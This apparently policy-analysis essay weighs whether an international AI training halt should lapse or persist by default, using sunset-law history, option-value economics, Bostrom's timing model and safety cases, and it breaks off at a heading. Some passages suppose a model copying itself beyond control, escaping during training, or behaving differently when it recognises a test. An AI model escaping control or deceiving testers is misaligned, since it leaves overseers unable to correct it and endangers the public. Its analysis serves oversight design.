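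An American national emergency expires by default, but it is very hard for anyone except the president to end one. In September 2026, President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks for another year (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The White House also extended the emergency over global illicit drug trafficking for a year, at a time when overdose deaths were down 14% and fentanyl deaths were down 22% (EconoTimes, 2026, *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year*). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48, and the White House added one more in August 2026 (*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

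It is possible to measure roughly how much work the end date does. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records what became of each emergency. The first 33 on the list date from November 1979 to September 2001:

| What happened | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president formally ended it | 22 |
| Still in force in June 2026 after repeated renewals | 9 |
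| Expired because no president renewed it | 1 |
| Never renewed and never formally ended | 1 |

The annual deadline by itself has ended almost no emergencies. The one clear expiry came in 2013, a year after a new emergency had begun to protect the same property. One of the emergencies over Iran also lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but it then continued. Presidents have ended other emergencies themselves, including those over South Africa in 1991 and Haiti in 1994, although at least four of the 22 ended only because a new emergency replaced them.

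The standard objection to sunset clauses is that renewal becomes routine. The American record supports this objection where the official who uses a power can also renew it by issuing a notice. In 1975, Congress considered a stricter rule, an amendment that would have ended any emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to extend it, but legislators rejected it. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, was still urging Congress to begin imposing limits in November 2026.

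Requiring the legislature to vote on each renewal does less than one might expect to keep emergency measures temporary. A state of emergency in Israel can last no more than a year at a time, but a simple majority of parliament can renew it indefinitely. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, the country had been under a state of emergency since its creation.

The French government can declare a state of emergency for twelve days, and only parliament can extend it. The government declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that it would end that month. That night an attacker killed 86 people in Nice, and within a week parliament had added six months. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after parliament had put milder versions of several emergency powers, including house searches, into ordinary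 law. Those provisions were due to expire in 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a firmer limit. Its temporary powers were to expire after two years, and every six months the government had to ask the House of Commons whether they should continue. If the Commons had refused, the powers would have ended within 21 days. It agreed all three times, first by 330 to 24, then by 484 to 76, and then without a count. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022, although the government extended a few by six months. But England's lockdowns rested mainly on a 1984 public health law, so the Act's end date did not govern the restrictions that most people noticed. A government whose AI halt expired might similarly be able to block large training runs under export controls or an existing licensing law.

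Ackerman could answer that these legislatures used simple majorities, which a governing party can usually supply. His escalator might have changed the British result if its threshold applied to all 650 members rather than to votes cast. Both recorded votes were above 80% of the votes cast, but they were 51% and 74% of all members, so neither would have met an 80% threshold on that basis. Ancient Rome had a cruder rule that worked better. Its dictators held emergency power for six months and could not be renewed, and Ackerman reports that none of about ninety in three hundred years overstayed.

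Research on ordinary sunset laws supports the same conclusion. Quandt's *The economic effects of sunset laws* summarises a study of American states and finds that such laws work best when legislators believe they will really expire and must actively choose to renew them. Otherwise the expiry dates become symbolic. Gersen cites a more pessimistic view from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who observed in 1982 that sunset reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

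An AI training halt would differ from most of these cases because it would restrict rich companies that would fight every renewal. American emergencies mostly block foreign assets and trade, and few American voters object. A closer comparison may be the US ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit. The ban had determined opponents, and Congress let it lapse in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Renewing a halt is unlikely to be routine if it needs ten of a council's 15 votes and the companies are lobbying against it.

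Where renewal is routine, though, an end date can leave people less free than having none. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, estimate that adding a sunset provision raises a bill's chance of passing by 60% on average, and by about 20% for bills that already include one. Legislators may add end dates to bills that are in trouble, which would hide the effect. To get around this, they use the number of children a legislator has as a source of variation in who includes a sunset. That works only if family size affects a bill's chances in no other way, which is hard to confirm, so the exact figures deserve caution. If the effect is real, a sunset clause helps a government obtain powers that it can then keep renewing.

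### When the restricted parties are a few large companies

Ackerman's moral case depends heavily on whom the emergency hurts. He is concerned about innocent people whom police detain without the usual evidence. He argues that six months of detention disrupts a life far more than a week does, so he wants the threshold to rise with time. A company barred from starting a large training run loses money, and perhaps its lead over a rival, but nobody goes to prison. A government can also compensate for financial losses more fully than for lost time. Ackerman's concern for detainees therefore does not justify a rule that lets four of the council's 15 members end a halt.

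Ackerman's escalator also protects minorities, since frightened majorities tend to aim emergency measures at groups with little political influence. AI companies are few, but they have political influence. They employ lobbyists, governments want their products, and the countries that host them would probably hold seats on any council. Under his top threshold, those governments and a few allies could block an extension of the halt on their own companies.

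The companies also know more about their models than anyone else, and a sunset clause may not get them to share what they know. Gersen expected temporary laws to make lobbyists more honest, because lobbyists must return to the same legislators and could suffer for having misled them. He tested this on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which had the US government share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Insurers told Congress that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was a unique risk that private markets could not cover. In fact, private insurers had not consistently covered natural disasters without government help in the previous fifty years, and insurance interests had sought a similar federal program for natural disasters in three earlier Congresses. Gersen admits that this is "something of an embarrassment" for his theory. Congress renewed the program in 2005 anyway,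 with higher thresholds for federal payment and another sunset.

Those insurers at least wanted a renewal and had to ask for it. An AI company under a permissive default wants the halt to expire, so it gains if the council reaches day 90 without learning anything alarming, and it has a strong reason to delay sharing bad test results. Under a restrictive default, the company needs ten votes before it can train, so it has a strong reason to produce evidence of safety, though it may still leave out results that don't help its case. A drafter who prefers a permissive default would need another way to get the evidence, such as giving inspectors access to the companies' tests from the first day.

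The liberal argument is still relevant to companies. Gersen's point about error holds no matter who is restricted, since a halt can be a mistake even if it directly affects only five firms. Companies also want different things. The firm with the best existing model might be content to see a ban on new models renewed, because it would keep competitors from catching up.

Barnett's enforcement argument becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts. At first, a ceiling on computation affects only the few companies that can afford to exceed it. But the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is 10^24 operations, which Barnett priced at about $1 million in 2023. As that price falls, universities and small businesses could break the limit, and inspectors would have to watch them too. If better methods made it possible to train dangerous models with less computation, the council would have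 to lower the ceiling, and the limit would then affect still more people. A ten-year halt might therefore require inspecting thousands of ordinary computer rooms, whereas a 90-day halt on a handful of companies takes little liberty from anyone else.

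## The argument for keeping the restriction in place

The case for a restrictive default starts from the idea that a council that can't decide should end up with the mistake it can still correct. Suppose the danger has passed by day 91 but the council keeps the halt anyway. It can lift the halt later, and the companies will have lost a few months. But if training resumes while the danger remains, a later vote may come too late, because nobody can recall a model that has copied itself onto computers in many countries, or bring back the people it has killed.

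Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can accept this argument. But it assumes that the council will learn something while it waits, that it will be able to lift the halt once it knows enough, and that waiting causes no irreversible loss. Critics dispute all three assumptions.

### What waiting is worth

Economists first studied the asymmetry in decisions about wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it can't easily turn a reservoir back into wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea that a decision-maker who expects to learn more has an extra reason to put off an irreversible step. Economists call the extra benefit of waiting option value, or quasi-option value.

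*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the idea in a two-period model, which is easy to adapt to the council with invented numbers. Suppose resuming training on day 91 brings benefits worth 10 over the next 90 days. After that, there is a 90% chance that training is safe and brings another 100, and a 10% chance that it does irreversible harm worth −500.

| | Council learns nothing in the next 90 days | Council learns whether training is safe |
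|---|---|---|
| Resume on day 91 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait 90 days, then decide | 40 | 90 |

If the council will learn nothing, it should resume at once, since it would only lose the first 10 by waiting. If it will learn the truth, it can wait and then resume only if training is safe, which has an expected value of 90 (90% of 100). The option value is 50, the difference between the two figures in the bottom row. It equals the expected harm the council avoids by finding out first (10% of 500).

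Waiting can be worthwhile even if the tests are imperfect. If they never raise a false alarm but detect a real danger only half the time, waiting is worth 65, which is still more than resuming. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the tests detect fewer than one in five real dangers.

Irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting. If the first 90 days of training were worth 60 instead of 10, the council should resume immediately, even though it might do irreversible harm and could learn the truth by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann stress this point, and quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but does not rule it out. Fisher and Hanemann instead criticize planners who ignore the prospect of learning, because those planners always understate the advantage of waiting.

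### Whether a halt teaches anything

Extending the halt has option value only if someone learns something in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. On day 90, the council therefore has to ask what it would know by day 180 that it doesn't already know. If it has no tests planned, it can't use option value to justify another 90 days. It would have to argue that the expected harm of resuming is already too high.

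How the council learns also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which happens with or without development, from dependent learning, which happens only through development. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil offshore. When learning is dependent, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for going ahead, at least a little. Nora Belrose objects that a halt would leave safety researchers with only old models to study, which amounts to claiming that learning about AI safety is dependent.

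Some learning about AI seems possible during a halt, and some seems to require further development. Outside testers can examine an existing model for months without anyone training a new one, but they can't test a method of control on a more capable model until someone trains it. When learning does require development, the amount matters. If one supervised training run would answer the question, the council could permit that run and keep the halt for everyone else. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argue that the right amount of development depends on how quickly further development stops producing new information.

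Economists have also argued about how general the result is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favors waiting in more cases than is generally recognized, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. That exception could matter if a halt caused heavy losses right away in return for safety much later.

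*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough estimate of what a halt could achieve. It models a company dividing its chips among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its chips into safety research would halve the danger from any later model about every 2.9 months, so a 90-day halt would allow one halving. A company that used the halt to serve more customers would reduce the danger much less, and the models already in use would remain dangerous throughout. Gan fitted the scenario to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If the true figure is 29 months per halving, a 90-day halt reduces the danger by only about 7%.

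In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) applies option value to regulation, proposing that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The article's second principle calls for special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. Only the first principle depends on regulators expecting to learn more about the harm. A council member who expects to learn nothing by day 180 could still vote for the halt on the basis of the second, but would then need some other reason to ever vote to lift it.

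Under either principle, the protection imposes a burden, and regulators should ask whether a less burdensome version exists. Giving an inspector the power to stop a training run halfway might preserve the council's option with less disruption than a ban on starting one.

### A break-even rule for the two defaults

The figure of 90 in the example depends on the council lifting the halt if it learns that training is safe. If the vote to lift it would probably fail even then, the council gains much less from waiting.

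The following rule takes account of failed votes on both sides. It is an original illustration, not a result from the literature, and its numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the danger remains at expiry.
- L is the irreversible loss if training resumes while the danger remains.
- C is the cost of one needless period of halt.
- r is the chance that a needed renewal vote fails.
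- f is the chance, in each period, that a justified lifting vote fails.

Under a permissive default, the loss occurs if the danger remains and the renewal fails, so the expected loss is p × r × L. Under a restrictive default, the cost arises if the danger has passed and the council fails to lift the halt. The first lifting vote fails with chance f and costs one needless period. The chance that the second fails too is f², and so on. The expected number of needless periods is f + f² + f³ + …, which adds up to f/(1 − f). The restrictive default is therefore better when

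p × r × L > (1 − p) × C × f/(1 − f).

Suppose L is 1,000, C is 10 and r is 0.3. The irreversible loss is then a hundred times as bad as a needless period of restriction, and three in ten needed renewals fail. The table shows how large p must be before the restrictive default is better.

| Chance that a justified lifting vote fails (f) | Expected needless periods | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.4% |
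| 50% | 1 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 4 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 39% |
| 99% | 99 | 77% |

A 1.4% chance that the danger remains is enough to justify the restrictive default if lifting votes fail as often as renewal votes, but the council must think the danger almost 40% likely if lifting votes fail 95% of the time. At 90 days each, 19 needless periods last nearly five years and 99 last about 24. The harm is equally irreversible in every row, so choosing a default based on the asymmetry also requires an estimate of entrenchment.

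Entrenchment may also grow during the halt. Suppose the first justified vote to lift it fails only 30% of the time, but after a failure opponents of training organise and each later vote fails 95% of the time. The expected number of needless periods is then six, and the break-even p is about 17%. A drafter who assumed that every vote fails 30% of the time would put the break-even p at 1.4%.

The rule understates the case for the restrictive default because it counts only one renewal. A danger that lasts a year requires about four renewals at 90-day intervals. If each has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 76%. A permissive default is therefore much riskier for a problem that will take a long time to fix than for one that engineers will probably fix within months.

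It also assumes that the council does not reimpose a halt after it lapses. If the council could reimpose a halt in time to prevent the harm in nine cases out of ten, the expected loss under a permissive default would fall by 90%. The break-even p would rise from 1.4% to 12.5% when f is 30%, and from 39% to 86% when f is 95%. Fast reimposition would therefore be a strong argument for letting halts expire. But a council that has just failed to find ten votes for a renewal may not find ten for a new halt a week later. A new halt might interrupt a large training run, because such runs take time, but it could not recover a finished model that someone had already stolen.

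The weakest inputs are C and L. In September 2026, Guthmann asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* what a halt costs per unit of time, having seen no great analysis of the question. L is even harder to estimate. If it stands for human extinction, many people would set it at far more than a hundred times the cost of a 90-day delay. Raising L to a million times that cost brings the break-even p below 0.1% even when f is 95%. The rule then supports keeping almost any halt for almost any reason, unless delay can also cause very large losses.

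### What delay costs people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence can do harm. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 15 million will die during a 90-day halt. Most of them would have died anyway, but if superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, each delay would deprive some people of their only chance to benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom an operation might be fatal but postponing it is also dangerous.

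Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the simplest version of the model, they can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. The second figure assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

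(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brought 60 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

Those figures compare an immediate launch with none at all. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. Each further year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies before it. The best waiting time is

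t = (1/s) × ln[x(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where x is now the risk of an immediate launch, s is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
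|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is fast, people soon have little left to wait for, and if it achieves nothing, they have no reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on the same condition. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

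Bostrom's figures are compatible with a 90-day halt. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. The figures count against halts that last for decades, but only in some versions of the model. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching if people value benefits 3% less for each year of delay. With the same discount and 1% safety progress a year, the best wait is 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again in both cases.

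The same calculations give an estimate of the harm from a needless 90-day delay. On Bostrom's basic assumptions, about 0.6% of people would die during the delay, each losing an expected 1,400 years of life, so the average loss is a little over eight years per person. In a catastrophe, the average person would lose 1,400 years, or about 170 times as much, which is close to the ratio of 100 in the break-even rule. With Bostrom's ratio and the same r, the break-even p is 0.8% when f is 30% and 27% when f is 95%. Someone who accepts Bostrom's view of the benefits can therefore still prefer a restrictive default, as long as the council can lift a halt when it should.

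This calculation assumes that a catastrophe is certain if training resumes while the danger remains. If the chance were one in ten, the break-even figures would be about 8% and 79%. The calculation also assumes that a halt on training delays superintelligence by the full length of the halt, which overstates the delay if companies catch up afterwards.

Later versions of the model are less favorable to a halt on training in particular, because it stops developers before they reach the stage at which Bostrom thinks a pause would help most. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligent work exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year. Starting from a 20% risk, the best pause is then 1.3 years if the system exists today, and under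 four months if it arrives after five years of steady safety progress. Bostrom therefore advises developers to build the system quickly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") and then pause before using it widely.

But this advice is safe only if developers can contain a finished model while they study it. The council in the opening example imposed its halt because the next generation of models might escape such control. The irreversible step could then come during training or internal testing, before anyone decides to launch the model.

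Bostrom also models a series of safety tests in which the decision-maker can launch or keep working after each one. Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%, and can either shorten or lengthen the average wait. Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, and a deadlocked council does not act on them under either default.

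The largest omission from Bostrom's models is future generations, which he leaves for later work. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom also says that the models do not by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

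### When the ban is hard to reverse

One of the ways Bostrom suggests a pause could backfire challenges the assumption that a mistaken halt is easier to reverse than a mistaken resumption. A brief moratorium might become a "permaban", or governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. A mistaken halt would then be irreversible too. The OECD says more generally that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents.

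Barnett expected vested interests and demands for proof to prolong a pause, but Bostrom describes how one could drag on even if everyone wanted it to end. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. A council could likewise postpone a frightening launch at every meeting while sincerely planning to go ahead next time. Alternatively, the people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, so they could wait a few decades. By the time they no longer could, younger people with the same reasons for delay might have replaced them.

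In the break-even rule, this means that f is high even if there is no organised opposition to lifting the halt. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing. A single company that pauses while it is ahead will start again when a rival catches up. A national moratorium has no such limit, although developers elsewhere may continue. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because it stops development everywhere, but it is also the kind that best prevents the catastrophe.

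How bad a permanent ban would be depends on whose losses count. On Bostrom's figures, if superintelligence would have been safe, people now alive would each lose 1,360 expected years under a ban, almost as many as the 1,400 they would lose in a catastrophe. For humanity over many generations, extinction would be much worse than a ban, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. People living under a ban could lift it a century later, unless it had brought a tyranny or some other disaster that they could not undo. The claim that a halt is reversible is therefore stronger for someone who cares about the long future than for someone who is 80.

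### Developers outside the halt

A restrictive default binds only the developers that the council has authority over. If other developers continue training, the council may prevent its own companies from causing a harm that one of the others causes a year later. In that case, L in the break-even rule should count only the part of the loss that the halt would prevent.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a country could halt alone before losing its lead. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In this scenario, a 90-day national halt would use up only part of the lead. A halt that continued for two years because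 nobody could win a vote to lift it would lose the lead.

If both countries stop, the problem becomes secret training. Chips keep accumulating during the halt, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats would need 12 months to reach it at the start of the halt but only 5.74 months after two years. As the other country's time to notice and respond shrinks, it needs more monitoring, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If the countries instead commit to safety research that each can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

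These dates come from assumed values, not measurements of the United States or China, but the mechanism is plausible without them. A treaty can provide that a halt continues until someone lifts it, but that provision will not keep a government in the treaty once the government believes it could no longer catch a cheater in time. The case for a restrictive default is therefore weaker for halts that the parties cannot verify.

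### Overhang and its size

Chips and methods that build up during a long halt could make its end dangerous, because capabilities might jump before anyone had adapted to the intermediate stages. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He suggests that in an extreme case, a halt could last until ordinary consumer hardware was enough for a dangerous model, and no government could then control it.

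Better methods could contribute more to the overhang than better chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds very fast progress, with the requirement falling several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. If methods kept improving at these rates during a halt, the same amount of computation would be worth this many times more when it ended:

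| Length of halt | Threefold yearly improvement | Tenfold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| One year | 3 | 10 |
| Two years | 9 | 100 |
| Five years | 243 | 100,000 |

The lower rows probably exaggerate, because a halt on large runs might itself slow the search for better methods. Researchers disagree about how much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under various limits on computation, and concludes that limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is less worrying for supporters of a halt. In its model, spending on computation also drives the discovery of methods, so the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to computation,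 and if computation grows half as fast, so does task length.

Neither study observed an actual halt. The first shows that researchers could have found many methods with small experiments, but not that they would have known which were worth using in a large model. Whitfill and colleagues rely on the steady growth of both computation and capability from 2019 to 2025, and describe their experimental evidence as limited. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, researchers working under a ceiling could find useful methods without seeing their full effect until large runs resumed.

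Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power. In the scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company's computing power quadruples during a one-year halt, but this only doubles the speed of its research. The company could also follow its original schedule a year late, using an eighth of its chips instead of half, and devote the rest to safety research. The chips built up during a halt are therefore less dangerous if rules still limit how companies can use them afterward.

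History offers little evidence on whether a technology leaps ahead after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for a case and found none. One reader suggested the warships limited by the Washington treaty. After the limits ended in 1936, according to the reader, the United States built only ten new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. The Second World War explains much of that building, so the example is weak evidence of what ending a treaty does on its own. In another reply, on the website of the research group AI Impacts, a commenter questioned whether other technologies are a fair comparison. Most of them advance only when people work on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computation, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training large models.

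AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that an overhang does no harm as long as the limits hold and nobody can evade them. It matters when a government suddenly reverses the policy. A permissive default can cause such a reversal on day 91 without a vote, but little overhang will have built up after only 90 days. A restrictive default avoids a sudden end while the council is deadlocked, but the overhang keeps growing. After five years, even a member who thought the original danger had passed might reasonably hesitate to lift the halt in a single vote.

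## Which side should have to win the vote

The break-even rule takes p, the danger at expiry, as given, but on day 90 someone has to supply the evidence for it and find the votes to act on it. A rule can give these two tasks to different parties. For example, it could require developers to show that training is safe, but still end the halt unless the governments that want it to continue win a renewal vote.

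The burden of proof affects how each member votes when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, while the burden of the vote affects the outcome when neither side has enough votes. If nine of the council's 15 members think developers must prove safety, and the test results are unclear, all nine will vote to renew the halt. But if the default is permissive and renewal requires ten votes, the halt still ends.

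| | Supporters of the halt must win the vote | Opponents of the halt must win the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must supply the evidence | Unclear evidence favors renewal, but a split council ends the halt | Unclear evidence favors the halt, and a split council keeps it |
| Supporters of the halt must supply the evidence | Unclear evidence favors training, and a split council ends the halt | Unclear evidence favors training, but a split council keeps the halt |

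Most people who write about AI halts would make the same side supply the evidence and win the vote. Belrose wants those who favor a moratorium to justify it, while the *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its prohibition at least until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe. The case for making developers supply evidence is considerably stronger than the case for making them win the vote.

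### What developers know and when they will share it

Developers know the most about their models, so a government that had to prove danger would have to get most of its evidence from the companies it wanted to restrict. The companies also profit if training resumes, so it is reasonable to ask them to pay for the tests.

A rule can go further and penalize silence. In 1989 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued for this in contract law, where courts fill gaps in contracts with default terms. They said courts should sometimes choose a term that one party dislikes, rather than the term most parties would have wanted, so that this party has a reason to reveal what it knows and negotiate a different one. They called this a penalty default.

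One of their examples is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The court held that the owners could not recover lost profits that the carrier had no reason to foresee. An owner who wants more protection must therefore tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

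A restrictive default could work in the same way on a company that wants to train. But the mill owner needs only the carrier's agreement to change the default, and the company needs the council's votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resuming training is worth V = $500 million to the company, and that preparing its evidence and revealing some trade secrets would cost K = $20 million. If the evidence raises the chance of a successful lifting vote by q, the company gains from disclosure when

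q × V > K,

which here means when q is above 4%. If enough members to block the vote have already decided to refuse, q is zero and the company keeps its evidence to itself. A high threshold for lifting a halt can therefore defeat the purpose of the penalty, because a handful of immovable members is then enough to make disclosure pointless.

If a halt covers the whole industry and one company's evidence would free all its competitors too, each company would prefer that another one paid for the tests and revealed its secrets. The council can avoid this by letting companies apply separately, so that the one that supplies the evidence gets the permission. Even then, the default doesn't penalise a market leader that is content for the halt to continue, and that company probably knows more about the most advanced models than any other.

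It is also unclear how much penalty defaults achieve in practice. Eric Posner, another legal scholar, argued in 2006 that contract law has none and that the usual examples have other explanations.

### The form the evidence could take

If developers must supply evidence, the council needs to know what to ask for. Good test scores are hard to judge because the developer chose the tests. A safety case is more useful because the developer must state a claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step.

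Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and it began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, which completing a general checklist might not show.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in 2024 and described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop the model if it tried. For a model strong enough to get past the safeguards, the developer would have to argue that it would behave well anyway. The fourth kind relies on the judgment of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

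A safety case for resuming training is harder to write than one for releasing a finished model, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to argue from predictions. It might claim that no model will escape its control during the run, and support this with four smaller claims:

- Smaller runs predict how capable the model will be at each stage.
- The developer will test the model at set points and stop if it exceeds the prediction.
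- The model cannot reach outside networks from the computers on which it runs.
- People who do not work for the developer can stop the run.

Outside testers could check the third claim by trying to break out, and the fourth by ordering a practice stop. The first claim is weaker, because abilities can appear sooner than expected from smaller models. A reviewer might therefore ask for more frequent tests during the run without rejecting the whole case.

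The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, which the manufacturer had finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An AI company under commercial pressure could do the same. Putting the burden of proof on developers helps only if the council has reviewers who can find the errors in their safety cases.

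### Why supporters of the halt might have to win the vote

Even an honest developer with competent reviewers cannot prove that a model is completely safe. Suppose testers give a model n independent chances to escape and it never does. If its chance of escaping in each test is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. This is below 5% when p is above roughly 3/n, so the testers can rule out those values of p with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, they can say only that p is probably below 1%. To show that p is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean tests.

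The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it would elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. A member who wants certainty can therefore always find a reason to refuse. If developers carry both burdens, a few such members can keep the halt in place no matter how good the evidence is.

A less stubborn member can have a similar effect by changing the standard. Suppose the council asks a company to fix the fault that let its model copy itself. The company does so, but some members then demand proof that the model cannot deceive its testers. The new demand may be reasonable if the tests revealed signs of deception, but it may also be a disguised refusal, and the company cannot easily tell which. If the company expects the standard to change again, it has less reason to pay for the next round of tests.

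The council could set the standard on the first day and require a vote to change it, but as with any condition-based halt, members could still disagree about whether the company has met it. If supporters of the halt have to win the vote, a minority that rejects all evidence of safety cannot extend it.

Unfortunately, it gives the same power to a minority that rejects all evidence of danger. Six members could let the halt end even after testers had watched a model escape. A drafter has to judge which of these minorities is more likely, and how much harm each could do before the council corrected the mistake.

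### Companies and the public

The answer depends partly on who can organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are better at pursuing their interests than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose five companies would each gain $1 billion if training resumed, and 300 million people would each bear an expected loss of $100. The public's total expected loss would be $30 billion, six times the companies' total gain. But each company would have reason to spend heavily on lobbying, while few people would give up a week's work to avoid losing $100.

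Timing puts the public at a further disadvantage. People are most attentive just after the alarm that led to the halt, and many will have lost interest by day 90. A permissive default requires them to organise again at every expiry, while a restrictive default shifts that work to the companies, which would lobby anyway. This is the best argument for requiring developers to win the vote as well as carry the burden of proof.

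This argument is weaker than it looks, because the public has interests on both sides. The patients a later model might help to cure are as scattered as the people it might harm, and most of them will never know what they lost. Some groups that benefit from a halt are also well organised, such as professions that fear for their jobs. Council members may also be more afraid of lifting a halt too early than of keeping it too long, because a member who votes to lift one just before a disaster will be blamed by name, while few people will remember who prolonged an unnecessary halt by 90 days.

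A permissive default is the bigger risk if the governments that host the AI companies have enough votes to block a renewal. A restrictive default is the bigger risk if those governments are too few to block anything and several other members oppose AI on principle. The burden of proof can stay with developers in both cases.

### How drug trials divide the two burdens

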